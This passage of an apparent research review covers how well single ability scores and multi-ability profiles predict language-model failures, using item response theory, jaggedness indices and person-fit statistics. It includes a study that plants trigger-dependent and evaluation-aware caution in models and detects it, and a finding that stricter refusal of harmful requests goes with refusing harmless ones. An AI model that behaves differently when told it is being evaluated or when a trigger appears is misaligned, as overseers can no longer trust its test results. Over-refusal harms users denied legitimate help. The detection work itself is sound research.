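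*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models and found a similar weakness on harder material. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and a second version of each with a red herring, a passage of about 37 words that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Every model answered every version five times, with and without a request to explain. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

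In separate conversations, the models also rated how hard each problem was, without solving it. Akimitsu sorted the results by the rating each model gave to the version without a red herring.

| Model's own rating | Accuracy without the red herring | Accuracy with it | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% |

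So the red herring did the most harm in the cases rated easiest. Part of the difference arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when a red herring is added. Such cases made up 42% of the hardest quarter and 14% of the easiest. When Akimitsu dropped every case in which the model had solved the plain problem less than half the time, the link between rating and harm halved and was no longer statistically significant.

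These problems are also not easy for people or for the models: most people couldn't begin to solve them, and the models failed a third of the ones they rated easiest. The same caution applies to *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), which reports that most reasoning models of mid-2025 scored below 60% on its easiest proof problems. The economics experiment does show that a model's own rating of a task is a weak guide to whether it will succeed, since the correlation between ratings and success was only −0.185.

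### Jaggedness

Many researchers now use the word "jaggedness" for uneven competence of this kind. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, trace the word to a 2023 study of knowledge workers. That study found that how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. Morris, Altman and colleagues call a model jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses depart from the typical human pattern. By this definition, a model that beats people by the same margin at everything, or trails them by the same margin at everything, is perfectly smooth.

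To measure this, they take a model's score on each task, subtract the human average, and divide by the standard deviation among people. They limit the result to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extremely superhuman skill can't dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1.02 below it on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between them, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, which gives an index of 0.91.

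In this example, the newer model is both better and smoother because it gained most where its predecessor was weak. In the 2024 study, by contrast, the gains came mainly on harder questions. Two tasks can't establish a trend, though, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. They also use an expert baseline for mathematics but a general human baseline for the visual puzzles. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in that subject, and the index would fall from 2.01 to 1.27 instead.

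Morris and colleagues argue that measuring jaggedness matters because users who see a model do expert work in one area tend to overestimate how well it does its worst tasks. They want developers to publish a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. They expect jaggedness to last, but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weak spots. Their index measures unevenness between kinds of task, so a model that failed a random 3% of easy items in every domain could score a perfect 0 for jaggedness, even though its users would still have to check its work on every task.

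### The reply: easy for people, hard for models

Defenders of the single score reply that most of these tasks are easy only for people. If nearly all models fail at counting letters, the task is hard for models, and it is not unusual for a capable model to fail it.

IRT makes the reply precise. Take an item that an average person passes about 95% of the time and an average model about 5% of the time, with discrimination a = 1.5. Calibrated on people, the item has difficulty b = −2. Calibrated on models, it has b = 2. Now consider a model two standard deviations above the average of whichever group provides the scale:

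| Calibration sample | Difficulty b | Ability θ | a(θ − b) | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2 | 2 | 6 | 0.25% |
| AI models | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |

A failure expected once in 400 attempts on the first scale is expected in half of attempts on the second. Both calculations are correct. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) explains that ability estimates lie on the scale of the population whose responses were used to estimate the item parameters, so an item is easy only relative to that population.

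The economics experiment partly fits this reply. Because the red herring hurt 37 of the 38 models, a fit to the models' answers would treat the altered problems as harder. But the worst-affected model lost 27.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy was about average, lost nothing, and higher difficulty alone can't easily explain that contrast. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of generated reasoning problems, offers more support. Across the models tested, accuracy on its easy problems correlated at 0.89 with accuracy on its hard ones, so the models that did best on one mostly did best on the other. But this correlation only describes how the models compare with each other, and it would have been the same if every model had scored ten points lower on the easy problems.

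The reply works only for failures that models share. When one strong model fails an item that most others pass, the item is still rated as easy for models, so the failure remains surprising. The reply also explains failures only after the fact, because a new task's difficulty for models hasn't been measured. That is a minor problem if the tasks that are harder for people are mostly harder for models too.

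### How far the two orders agree

As described earlier, the difficulty of exam questions for students matches their difficulty for models only weakly, but hardly any of the questions that students find easiest are too hard for most models. Li and colleagues, who made that comparison, also asked the models to rate how difficult the questions would be for students. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual difficulty for students, and better models didn't always give better ratings. The correlation was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

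The ratings were hardly better at predicting the models' own errors. When comparing a question it got wrong with one it got right, a model had rated the question it missed as harder only 56% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did best, at 67%. Users therefore can't learn much about whether a model will succeed at a task by asking it how hard the task is.

In word puzzles, models and people differ more sharply in what they find hard. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players try to find every common word they can make from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word. For each word, the researchers had data on how many of 10,000 players found it. They tested seven models in 39 combinations of model and settings. The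 correlation between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across models.

Some of the words the models missed are ordinary. Players found "data" 91% of the time, while the models found it 6% of the time. For "loll", the figures were 83% and 2%. Tuck and Verma list ten words that more than 80% of players found and that the models found less than 8% of the time. Many of these have doubled or repeated letters. Tuck and Verma suspect that models favour typical-looking letter sequences, but they haven't tested this.

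Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini missed "data" and "loll" in most of their attempts, so the weaker models in the sample can't fully explain the high miss rates. Qwen models of modest size made up 30 of the 39 combinations, and the best of them found only about 23% of all words. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, which makes 195 attempts, and a 94% miss rate leaves about 12 successes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini made 45 of those attempts, so even if all 12 successes were theirs, they missed "data" at least 33 times. For "loll", the same reasoning gives at least 25 misses in 27 attempts.

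In these failures, a model left a word out of a list, which is a milder fault than giving a wrong answer. Players could also consult hints, such as a table of the remaining words' first letters and lengths, so "easy for people" here partly means easy with help. Neither Haiku nor GPT-5-mini was its developer's strongest model.

A later study includes a much stronger model. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. They gave each of 200 puzzles to three people and to a range of models. The people solved 54% on average. The results allow a direct check of the claim that more capable models do no better on easy items.

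The table below compares GPT-4.1, from April 2025, with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, from July 2026. The prediction column uses a one-ability calculation, which assumes that only ability changed and that all puzzles discriminate equally. Under those assumptions, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) should rise by the same amount in every group. On the puzzles that none of the three people solved, accuracy rose from 31.4% to 72.5%, a log-odds increase of 1.75, so the calculation applies that increase to the other groups.

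| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted | GPT-5.6 Sol, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 31.4% | (used for the prediction) | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 50.0% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 68.6% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 78.9% | 95.6% | 95.3% |

Failures on the easiest puzzles, those that all three people solved, fell from 21.1% to 4.7%, almost exactly what the improvement on the hardest puzzles predicts. The close match is partly luck, since the group has only 57 puzzles, and failures in the second group were lower than predicted. But the result is the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues saw between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. For this kind of task, a single ability described the progress well, and greater ability made failures on easy items less likely.

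However, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about one in twenty of the puzzles that all three people solved, even though it solved almost three quarters of those that none of them solved. Van Noord and Voors tested each puzzle with the clues in all six possible orders, so one unlucky ordering probably doesn't explain these failures. Some may be on puzzles that these three people happened to find easy but most people would not. Faulty puzzles and wrong answer keys can also produce apparent failures, though the researchers checked many of the wrong answers by hand and accepted several valid alternatives.

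### Scoring models on a human scale

If the two orders differ, one option is to use the human one. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, did this with ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam. They scored ten models with the official item parameters, which the Brazilian education authority had estimated from the answers of human candidates. The exam uses a three-parameter formula, which adds to the two-parameter one a chance c of guessing the right answer:

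P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing term changes how much each right answer counts towards ability. In the two-parameter formula, a right answer counts in proportion to a, whatever the item's difficulty. With the guessing term, its weight is a multiplied by the chance of success without guessing and divided by the chance of success with it. Suppose a = 1 and c = 0.2. For an item two units easier than the test-taker's ability, the chance of success is 0.88 without guessing and 0.90 with it, so the weight is 0.97. For an item two units harder, the chances are 0.12 and 0.30, so the weight is 0.40. A right answer on the harder item raises the ability estimate less because it might well be a lucky guess.

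This formula can therefore partly separate two models with the same total. DeepSeek R1 got 75.4% of the questions right and GPT-4o got 74.9%, but R1's ability was 1.27 and GPT-4o's was 1.73. DeepSeek V3 got 72.1% right and had an ability of 1.70. R1's ability was probably lower because more of its correct answers were on questions that are hard for people. In mathematics, the hardest subject for the candidates, R1 got 68% and GPT-4o got 30%. In the other three subjects, R1 trailed GPT-4o by 9 to 13 points. Differences in the questions' discrimination may also have contributed.

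A score on the human scale penalises a model for failing items that candidates find easy, which a percentage can't do. But the model won't necessarily behave like a candidate with the same score. GPT-4o's score of 1.73 is far above the average candidate's, yet its 30% in mathematics is below the candidates' average of 34%. An ability estimate means the same thing in two groups only if the items behave the same way in both (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026), and here they don't. The human scale shows that GPT-4o departs from the human pattern, but the single score doesn't show where it does.

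### Which kind of easy a user needs

When users decide what to delegate to a model, the relevant meaning of "easy" is "easy for people", because users can judge that in advance. Learning afterwards that a task was hard for models explains the error, but too late to prevent it.

Even a few tasks that are unexpectedly hard for models can account for most of the errors. Suppose that 98.7% of a user's routine tasks have b = −2 for models and the other 1.3% have b = 2, all with a = 1.5. The 1.3% is only illustrative and comes from the exam data from Li and colleagues, where it is the highest share of student-easy questions that most models failed. A model with ability 2 fails 0.25% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of about 0.9%. That is nearly four times what the user would expect if every task were as easy as it looks, and almost three quarters of the errors come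 from the hard tasks. A more capable model, with ability 3, would bring the overall rate down to about 0.3%, so the single score still has some value, but the user can't tell from it which tasks to check.

How hard a task is for models predicts failure better than how hard it is for people, provided someone has measured model difficulty on tasks like the user's own. Without such measurements, a user needs some way to tell from the task itself whether it belongs to the 1.3%.

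## The case for a profile: several abilities matched to what a task demands

People who favour ability profiles think a capable model usually fails an easy-looking task because the task needs something the model is bad at, such as reading a chart or keeping track of dates. They also think anyone who reads the task carefully can spot that need. On this view, predicting a failure requires describing how good the model is at each of several things and how much of each the task demands.

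### Adding a second ability to the formula

Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities, and gives each item a separate difficulty and discrimination for each ability. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, write the two-parameter version as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ aₖ(θₖ − bₖ)))

where the sum runs over the abilities, θₖ is the model's k-th ability, and aₖ and bₖ are the item's discrimination and difficulty on that ability. If aₖ is zero, the item doesn't depend on that ability at all. With only one ability, this is the formula from the start of the report.

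Suppose a model has reasoning ability θ₁ = 2 and picture-reading ability θ₂ = −2. A text item with a₁ = 1.5, b₁ = −2 and a₂ = 0 gives a sum of 6, so the model fails it 0.25% of the time, as before. Another item asks for a number from a simple chart. Its reasoning difficulty is also −2, but reasoning matters little (a₁ = 0.3) and picture reading matters a lot (a₂ = 1.5, b₂ = −1). The sum is 0.3 × 4 + 1.5 × (−1) = −0.3, so the model fails 57% of the time, even though it reasons far better than average. The chart item is still easy for models, since an average model, with both abilities at 0, fails it only 11% of the time.

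A single-ability fit would average over picture-reading ability. If the two abilities are unrelated across models, it would predict a failure rate of about 12% for models this good at reasoning. That rate is right for the group as a whole, but it doesn't show which models will fail.

The accuracy of a profile's predictions depends on how it assumes abilities combine. The formula adds its terms, so a surplus of one ability can make up for a shortage of another. That suits a task that can be solved in two ways, but a model that can't read a chart can't work out the number by reasoning. If the chart item had a discrimination of 1.5 on both abilities, the sum would be 4.5 and the predicted failure rate only 1.1%. A non-compensatory version, which multiplies the chances of meeting each demand separately, predicts a failure rate of 82% for the same model and item.

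### Safety scores that pull in opposite directions

The clearest sign of more than one dimension comes from safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items in eight benchmarks. Most test whether a model refuses harmful requests, one tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, and one tests whether it tells the truth. They estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities of the 134 models with complete data.

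A single factor explained 47% of the variance but fit the data very badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.32, where 0 is perfect and analysts usually reject anything above about 0.1. Two factors explained 69% but still fell short of the usual standard, with a comparative fit index of 0.88. Three factors explained 77% and raised the index to 0.97. The researchers called these three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

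Answering a harmless question is easy for most people, but models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 on two of the main benchmarks. If the two abilities are normally distributed and their correlation is −0.7, only about one in four models above the median at refusing harmful requests would also be above the median at answering harmless ones.

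Refusal depends partly on what developers train a model to do, so this result doesn't show that abilities such as arithmetic and reading also vary separately. Scores on capability benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. The third factor is also less well supported than the other two. It is defined by AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers marked by searching answers for fixed strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect the marking method. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors, and another kept two.

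### Predicting withheld answers

Critics of profiles object that an ability found by a computer may not correspond to anything people can name. They also object that extra abilities may fit noise, because adding abilities nearly always improves the fit to answers the analyst has already seen. Supporters usually reply by withholding some answers, fitting the rest, and seeing which method best predicts the withheld ones.

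How much that test shows depends on the method the profile is compared with. A benchmark average doesn't account for how hard each item is, so almost any method that does will beat it. To justify its extra scores, a profile has to predict better than a single ability score combined with the difficulty of each item.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI lab Ai2, fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The fit used no labels for what each benchmark was meant to measure, but it still produced two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. The method predicted withheld answers correctly 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a language model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall.

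Difficulty alone could produce part of that gain. Suppose a model passes 95% of the easy half of a benchmark and 45% of the hard half. Its average is 70%, so predicting a pass every time is right 70% of the time. Predicting passes on the easy half and failures on the hard half is right 75% of the time, without using a second ability dimension. Ai2's comparison can't separate this effect from the benefit of the second dimension.

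BenchMIRT also offers some support for a single capability score. All six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the same dimension, at 0.67 to 0.97. Ai2 reports that the plain benchmark average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on withheld items. The method was more useful for showing what a test measures. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias usually classed as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and at −0.06 with safety.

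Stewart and colleagues made the fairer comparison on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They took 81 models' answers to 398 items, hid a random fifth of the answers, and predicted them from the rest, repeating this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of what the model did. A lower log-loss is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693. The last column of the table converts the log-loss back into a typical probability, exp(−loss).

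| Abilities in the fit | Log-loss on hidden answers | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.470 | 63% |
| One, with a guessing term for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten, unnamed | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three, named in advance | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, named in advance | 0.255 | 77% |

A profile does fit better here, but by less than it appears from the first row. Adding a guessing term to the one-ability formula closes more than two thirds of the gap between the worst fit and the best. Using several abilities accounts for the rest, from 0.322 to 0.255.

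The table also helps answer the objection about names. Going from two unnamed abilities to ten made almost no difference, so we can't tell from the data how many abilities there are. The three named abilities came from HarmBench's categories: direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. They predicted better than any number of unnamed abilities and needed fewer parameters. Ai2 found independently that the copyright questions had much less to do with safety than the rest of HarmBench.

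Differences in named abilities may also explain some weaknesses that look peculiar to certain models. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal ability and found items that one company's models passed more often. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models on these separate abilities instead. The sample had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, so the comparison could have missed some real differences between the companies.

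A profile can look better than it is if the one-ability model it is compared with predicts badly, as a smaller study shows. In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju gave seven models 11,000 poker decisions and compared their choices with those of a game-theory program. Adding unnamed abilities to the one-ability model made the predictions worse. Sorting the decisions into 11 groups by fixed rules made them much better, reducing the log-loss from 0.883 to 0.547. But the one-ability model was easy to beat, because a log-loss of 0.883 is worse than predicting 50% every time. The groups also depended on the correct action, which nobody knows for a new decision. In a related test with eight skill groups, randomly shuffled labels still produced about half the improvement.

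The poker results also show that a high score can reflect a habit rather than an ability. The weakest model scored highest in the study on decisions where calling was the right move, because it tended to call whatever the situation.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) raises the further concern that single scores may mostly measure model size. Kearns used a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, and those capabilities, plus measurement error, determine benchmark results. On data from a public leaderboard, this removed a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for size. It also predicted results on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that does not separate capabilities from size.

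That is evidence for separable capabilities, but the existing method also used several capabilities, so the comparison doesn't test a profile against a single score. The comparison also uses benchmark totals, which are easier to predict than single answers. If a general score predicts failures well, users have little reason to mind that it largely reflects model size.

### Rating a task before any model has tried it

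All these methods estimate an item's properties from the answers of models that have already tried it, so they can't be used on a new task. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that uses a task's text to estimate what the task demands. Lexin Zhou, the paper's lead author, also led the 2024 study of 32 models.

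ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. The time scale separates long tasks from hard ones, because ten simple sums require no more mathematical skill than one but give more chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

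The scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, and the levels are meant to reflect human performance. A task is at level 0 if at least 95% of people would get it right. For a harder task, the level is the lowest l at which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who gets it right. (The paper's definition uses "highest", but then no task would have a definite level.) Level 1 therefore covers tasks that about 26% to 95% of people would get right, and level 2 covers those that about 3% to 26% would.

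Zhou and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb and haven't calibrated it against people's answers. They put a typical item from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, at level 2 for quantitative reasoning, but far more than a quarter of adults could probably solve it. The levels are better read as a ranking of demands than as a measure of how many people would succeed.

GPT-4o rates each question by picking a level from a written rubric, which describes each level and gives examples. The researchers used it to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated 900 questions themselves and settled large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. People who hadn't worked on the study might agree with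 GPT-4o less.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions where no other demand is higher than the one being measured, and plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results, and the ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The calculation uses only the model's own answers, so this figure won't change when new models appear. Repeating the calculation for every scale gives a profile of 18 abilities.

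In the preprint of their study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give a small example of how to use a profile. On four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so comparing the averages would suggest that the model will succeed. The profile predicts failure, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

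The 15 models in the study had profiles of different shapes. Knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size, while reasoning abilities were higher in models trained to reason before answering. Llama-3.1-405B, a very large model, got 68.3% of the questions right, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason got 69.8%. From this pattern, we should expect the Llama model to lose more of its points on reasoning and the DeepSeek model to lose more on knowledge, though their totals are almost the same.

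### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest (an average of many decision trees) for each model. The forest uses a question's 19 numbers, but not the 18 ability scores, to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compare it with a forest that uses word embeddings (numerical summaries of the question's words) and with a small Llama model that they trained to predict success from the question's text.

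The table gives two measures, each averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama model |
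|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| From new tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separate successes from failures no better than the trained Llama model does, though their probabilities are more accurate. They do better on unfamiliar material, which is what matters to someone with a new task. Suppose a model fails 5% of tasks and a user checks the 20% of tasks with the lowest predicted chance of success. If the predictions for successes and failures follow normal curves of equal spread, the user would catch about two thirds of the failures with an AUROC of 0.84 and about half with an AUROC of 0.75. Checking a random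 20% of tasks would catch only 20% of the failures.

The predictions were less useful for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Their AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. The researchers think this is mainly because their collection has too few very hard questions and doesn't cover enough combinations of demands.

These results don't yet show that a profile predicts better than one score combined with item difficulty. The paper's single-score baseline is average accuracy, which predicts the same chance of success on every question and therefore has an AUROC of 0.5. A fairer baseline would use the ratings to estimate one difficulty for each question, shared by all models, and compare it with one ability for each model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an existing formula of this kind, the linear logistic test model, in the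 supplement.

Even if models differed in only one ability, the forests could reach a high AUROC, because questions with high demands would be harder for every model. The results are good evidence that much of a new task's difficulty can be predicted from its text, but that also supports the use of a single score. It is unclear how many scales the forests need. The 2025 preprint reports comparably good predictions from only six, while the *Nature* article says that no subset predicted nearly as well as the full set.

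### Failures on questions with low demands

Five of the 20 benchmarks make low demands on nearly every scale, and GPT-4o failed their questions far less often than the study's questions overall, of which it failed 28.7%. It failed 1.1% in Date Arithmetic, 1.2% in TimeDial, 4.4% in GRE & GMAT, 4.9% in MCTACO and 11.0% in TimeQA. TimeQA's higher rate may come from its demand for everyday knowledge, which averages 2.4. The failures in Date Arithmetic and TimeDial may be mostly marking errors, since a manual check of 100 marked answers found two marked wrongly.

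Ability profiles contain little direct evidence about the easiest tasks. A question counts towards the curve at level 0 only if its other demands are also 0, and Zhou and colleagues note that this usually leaves no questions at that level. The curve there is extrapolated from harder questions. They explain in the supplement that it stays below 100% because a model still has to understand the question and know that it should answer, and they compare this to the "inattention" term in some IRT models. Like the cap in the four-parameter formula, this limit allows for failures that don't depend on any measured demand.

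The forests can use questions with low demands, but their probabilities may not be accurate enough to predict failures on easy tasks. Their average calibration error on new benchmarks is 3.7 percentage points, more than the difference between failing 1% of easy tasks and failing 4%. That average covers all questions, so the error on easy ones may be larger or smaller.

The scales may also miss failures caused by a task's misleading resemblance to a well-known text. Models did badly on edited puzzles such as the chameleon one, but these puzzles look familiar and need very little reasoning, so a forest would probably predict success from their ratings.

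## Do capable models' answers follow the order of difficulty?

If one ability score is enough to predict where a model fails, the model should fail steadily less often as items get easier. Person-fit analysis checks this for one model at a time, using its answers and the item difficulties estimated from the calibration sample. The analysis covers only the items in a benchmark, so it can't show how often models fail easy tasks in general. But it can identify a model like B, which fails the easy items and passes the hard ones.

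### Counting Guttman errors

The simplest measure of person fit is the number of Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the test-taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one. A test-taker who passes k of n items can make at most k(n − k) such errors. Of the two models that each passed 70 of 100 items, A made none and B made the maximum, 70 × 30 = 2,100.

A few Guttman errors are normal, because passing and failing are partly a matter of chance. On five items with discrimination 1 and difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a test-taker of ability 0 who behaves exactly as the two-parameter formula predicts makes about 0.7 Guttman errors on average.

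Counting Guttman errors has two weaknesses. The count ignores how far apart the items are in difficulty, so failing an item at 0 and passing one at 1 counts the same as failing one at −2 and passing one at 2. It also assumes that every test-taker finds the same items easier, which is false when discriminations differ. Suppose one item has difficulty b = −2 and discrimination a = 0.5, and another has b = −1 and a = 1.5. A weak model with ability −1.5 has a 56% chance of passing the first and a 32% chance of passing the second. A strong model with ability 2 has an 88% chance of passing the first and a 99% chance of passing the second. The first item has the lower difficulty, yet any model with ability above −0.5 is more likely to fail it than the second. If a strong model fails the first and passes the second, this counts as a Guttman error, even though the formula predicts that this result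 is more likely than the reverse.

### The l_z statistic

Statisticians often use a measure called l_z instead, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985. It starts from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the test-taker's exact pattern of answers:

l = Σ [uⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − uⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

As before, uⱼ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Pⱼ is the predicted chance of success. The analyst subtracts the value of l expected at that ability and divides by its standard deviation:

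l_z = (l − E(l)) / SD(l)

The expected value is Σ [Pⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]. The variance is Σ wⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ), where wⱼ = aⱼ(θ − bⱼ) is the gap between ability and difficulty, multiplied by aⱼ. A strongly negative l_z means that the answers are much less probable than expected, and a positive l_z means that they follow the order of difficulty more closely than average.

For the five items above, with θ fixed at 0, the chances of success are 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12%. The log-likelihood has an expected value of −2.59 and a standard deviation of 1.11. The table compares three test-takers who each pass three items.

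| Difficulties of the items passed | Guttman errors | Probability of the pattern | Log-likelihood | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0 | 0 | 20.7% | −1.57 | +0.91 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1.0% | −4.57 | −1.79 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 0.05% | −7.57 | −4.49 |

All three patterns have the same total and so, with equal discriminations, the same ability estimate. The first pattern is about 400 times as probable as the last. On a long test, l_z roughly follows a standard normal curve, so a cutoff of −1.96 should flag about 2.5% of test-takers who fit the formula. Five items are too few for this to hold, since the highest possible l_z on them at this ability is +0.91.

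In practice nobody knows a model's true ability, so analysts use an estimate. They take the estimate from the same answers that they are about to judge, which makes those answers look less surprising than they are. As a result, l_z varies less than a standard normal variable, and the usual cutoff flags too few test-takers. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Corrected Version of "Simplicity Above Elegance"*, derives a simpler form of it. The analyst replaces the variance with

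Σ wⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) − Var(θ̂) × (Σ P′ⱼwⱼ)²

where θ̂ is the estimated ability and P′ⱼ is the slope of the item's curve, which equals aⱼPⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) in the two-parameter model. For the three patterns in the table, the estimated ability is 0.59 and the correction removes only 4% of the variance. But for a test-taker with ability 2 it removes 47%. On a long test made up of copies of these five items, the uncorrected cutoff would then flag about 0.4% of well-fitting test-takers instead of 2.5%. Without the correction, person fit is therefore most lenient towards very strong and very weak models.

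The corrected version is accurate even on fairly short tests. In Sinharay's simulations, a cutoff meant to flag 1% of well-fitting test-takers flagged 1.2% on a 12-item test and 1.1% on a 72-item test. He advises examiners who suspect cheating to combine the result with other evidence, such as seating charts and interviews. For an AI model, the equivalent is to run the suspicious items again.

Even a correct test can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model with ability 2 has blind spots that make it fail a random 3% of all items, in addition to its ordinary errors. On a 60-item test with difficulties spread evenly over the same five values, the corrected l_z would fall below −1.96 only about one time in eight, compared with about two times in three on a 1,000-item test. If all the items were equally easy and discriminated equally, every pattern with the same total would be equally probable,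 so l_z could not detect the blind spots, and they would only make the model look slightly less able.

### Planted changes

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit by deliberately changing models' behaviour. They used 196 items from HarmBench, where refusing a harmful request counts as a pass. They told the models that this was an evaluation and to be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for the category of harm they were worst at refusing, and some only for items containing a trigger phrase. The researchers set the l_z cutoff so that it flagged 10% of unaltered models.

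Person fit flagged 90% of the runs in which the change was confined to one category and 97% of those in which it depended on the trigger, but only 35% of those in which it applied everywhere. A model that becomes more cautious about everything looks much like a different model with a higher ability to refuse, and the estimated ability in these runs rose by a median of 1.69. Detecting these uniform changes required an earlier ability estimate for comparison. A 40-item retest flagged 84% of them, and the two methods together flagged 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

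These changes added passes, so they don't show how well person fit detects extra failures on easy items, but the same reasoning applies. A model that fails only tasks involving dates will have an odd pattern of answers, while one that gets slightly worse at everything will look like an ordinary weaker model, and its lower score will describe it fairly.

The same researchers also found that models with nearly the same abilities fail different items. In 41 of the 8,911 pairs of models they compared, a 40-item test could not separate the two models on any of the eight benchmarks. The models in these pairs still got different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total, and on at least 284 items in every pair.

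A single-ability formula also predicts that equally able models will disagree, because each passes an item with some probability. But if those disagreements were random, a model would disagree with its own earlier answers about as often as with another equally able model's. To identify the models behind 16 online services, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues again collected answers to 500 items chosen for the purpose, then matched each service to the reference model whose answers it most resembled. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Much of what the ability score leaves out is therefore stable between runs, as METR's repeated runs also suggested. These were safety items, though, and the result doesn't show how many of the stable differences were on easy ones.

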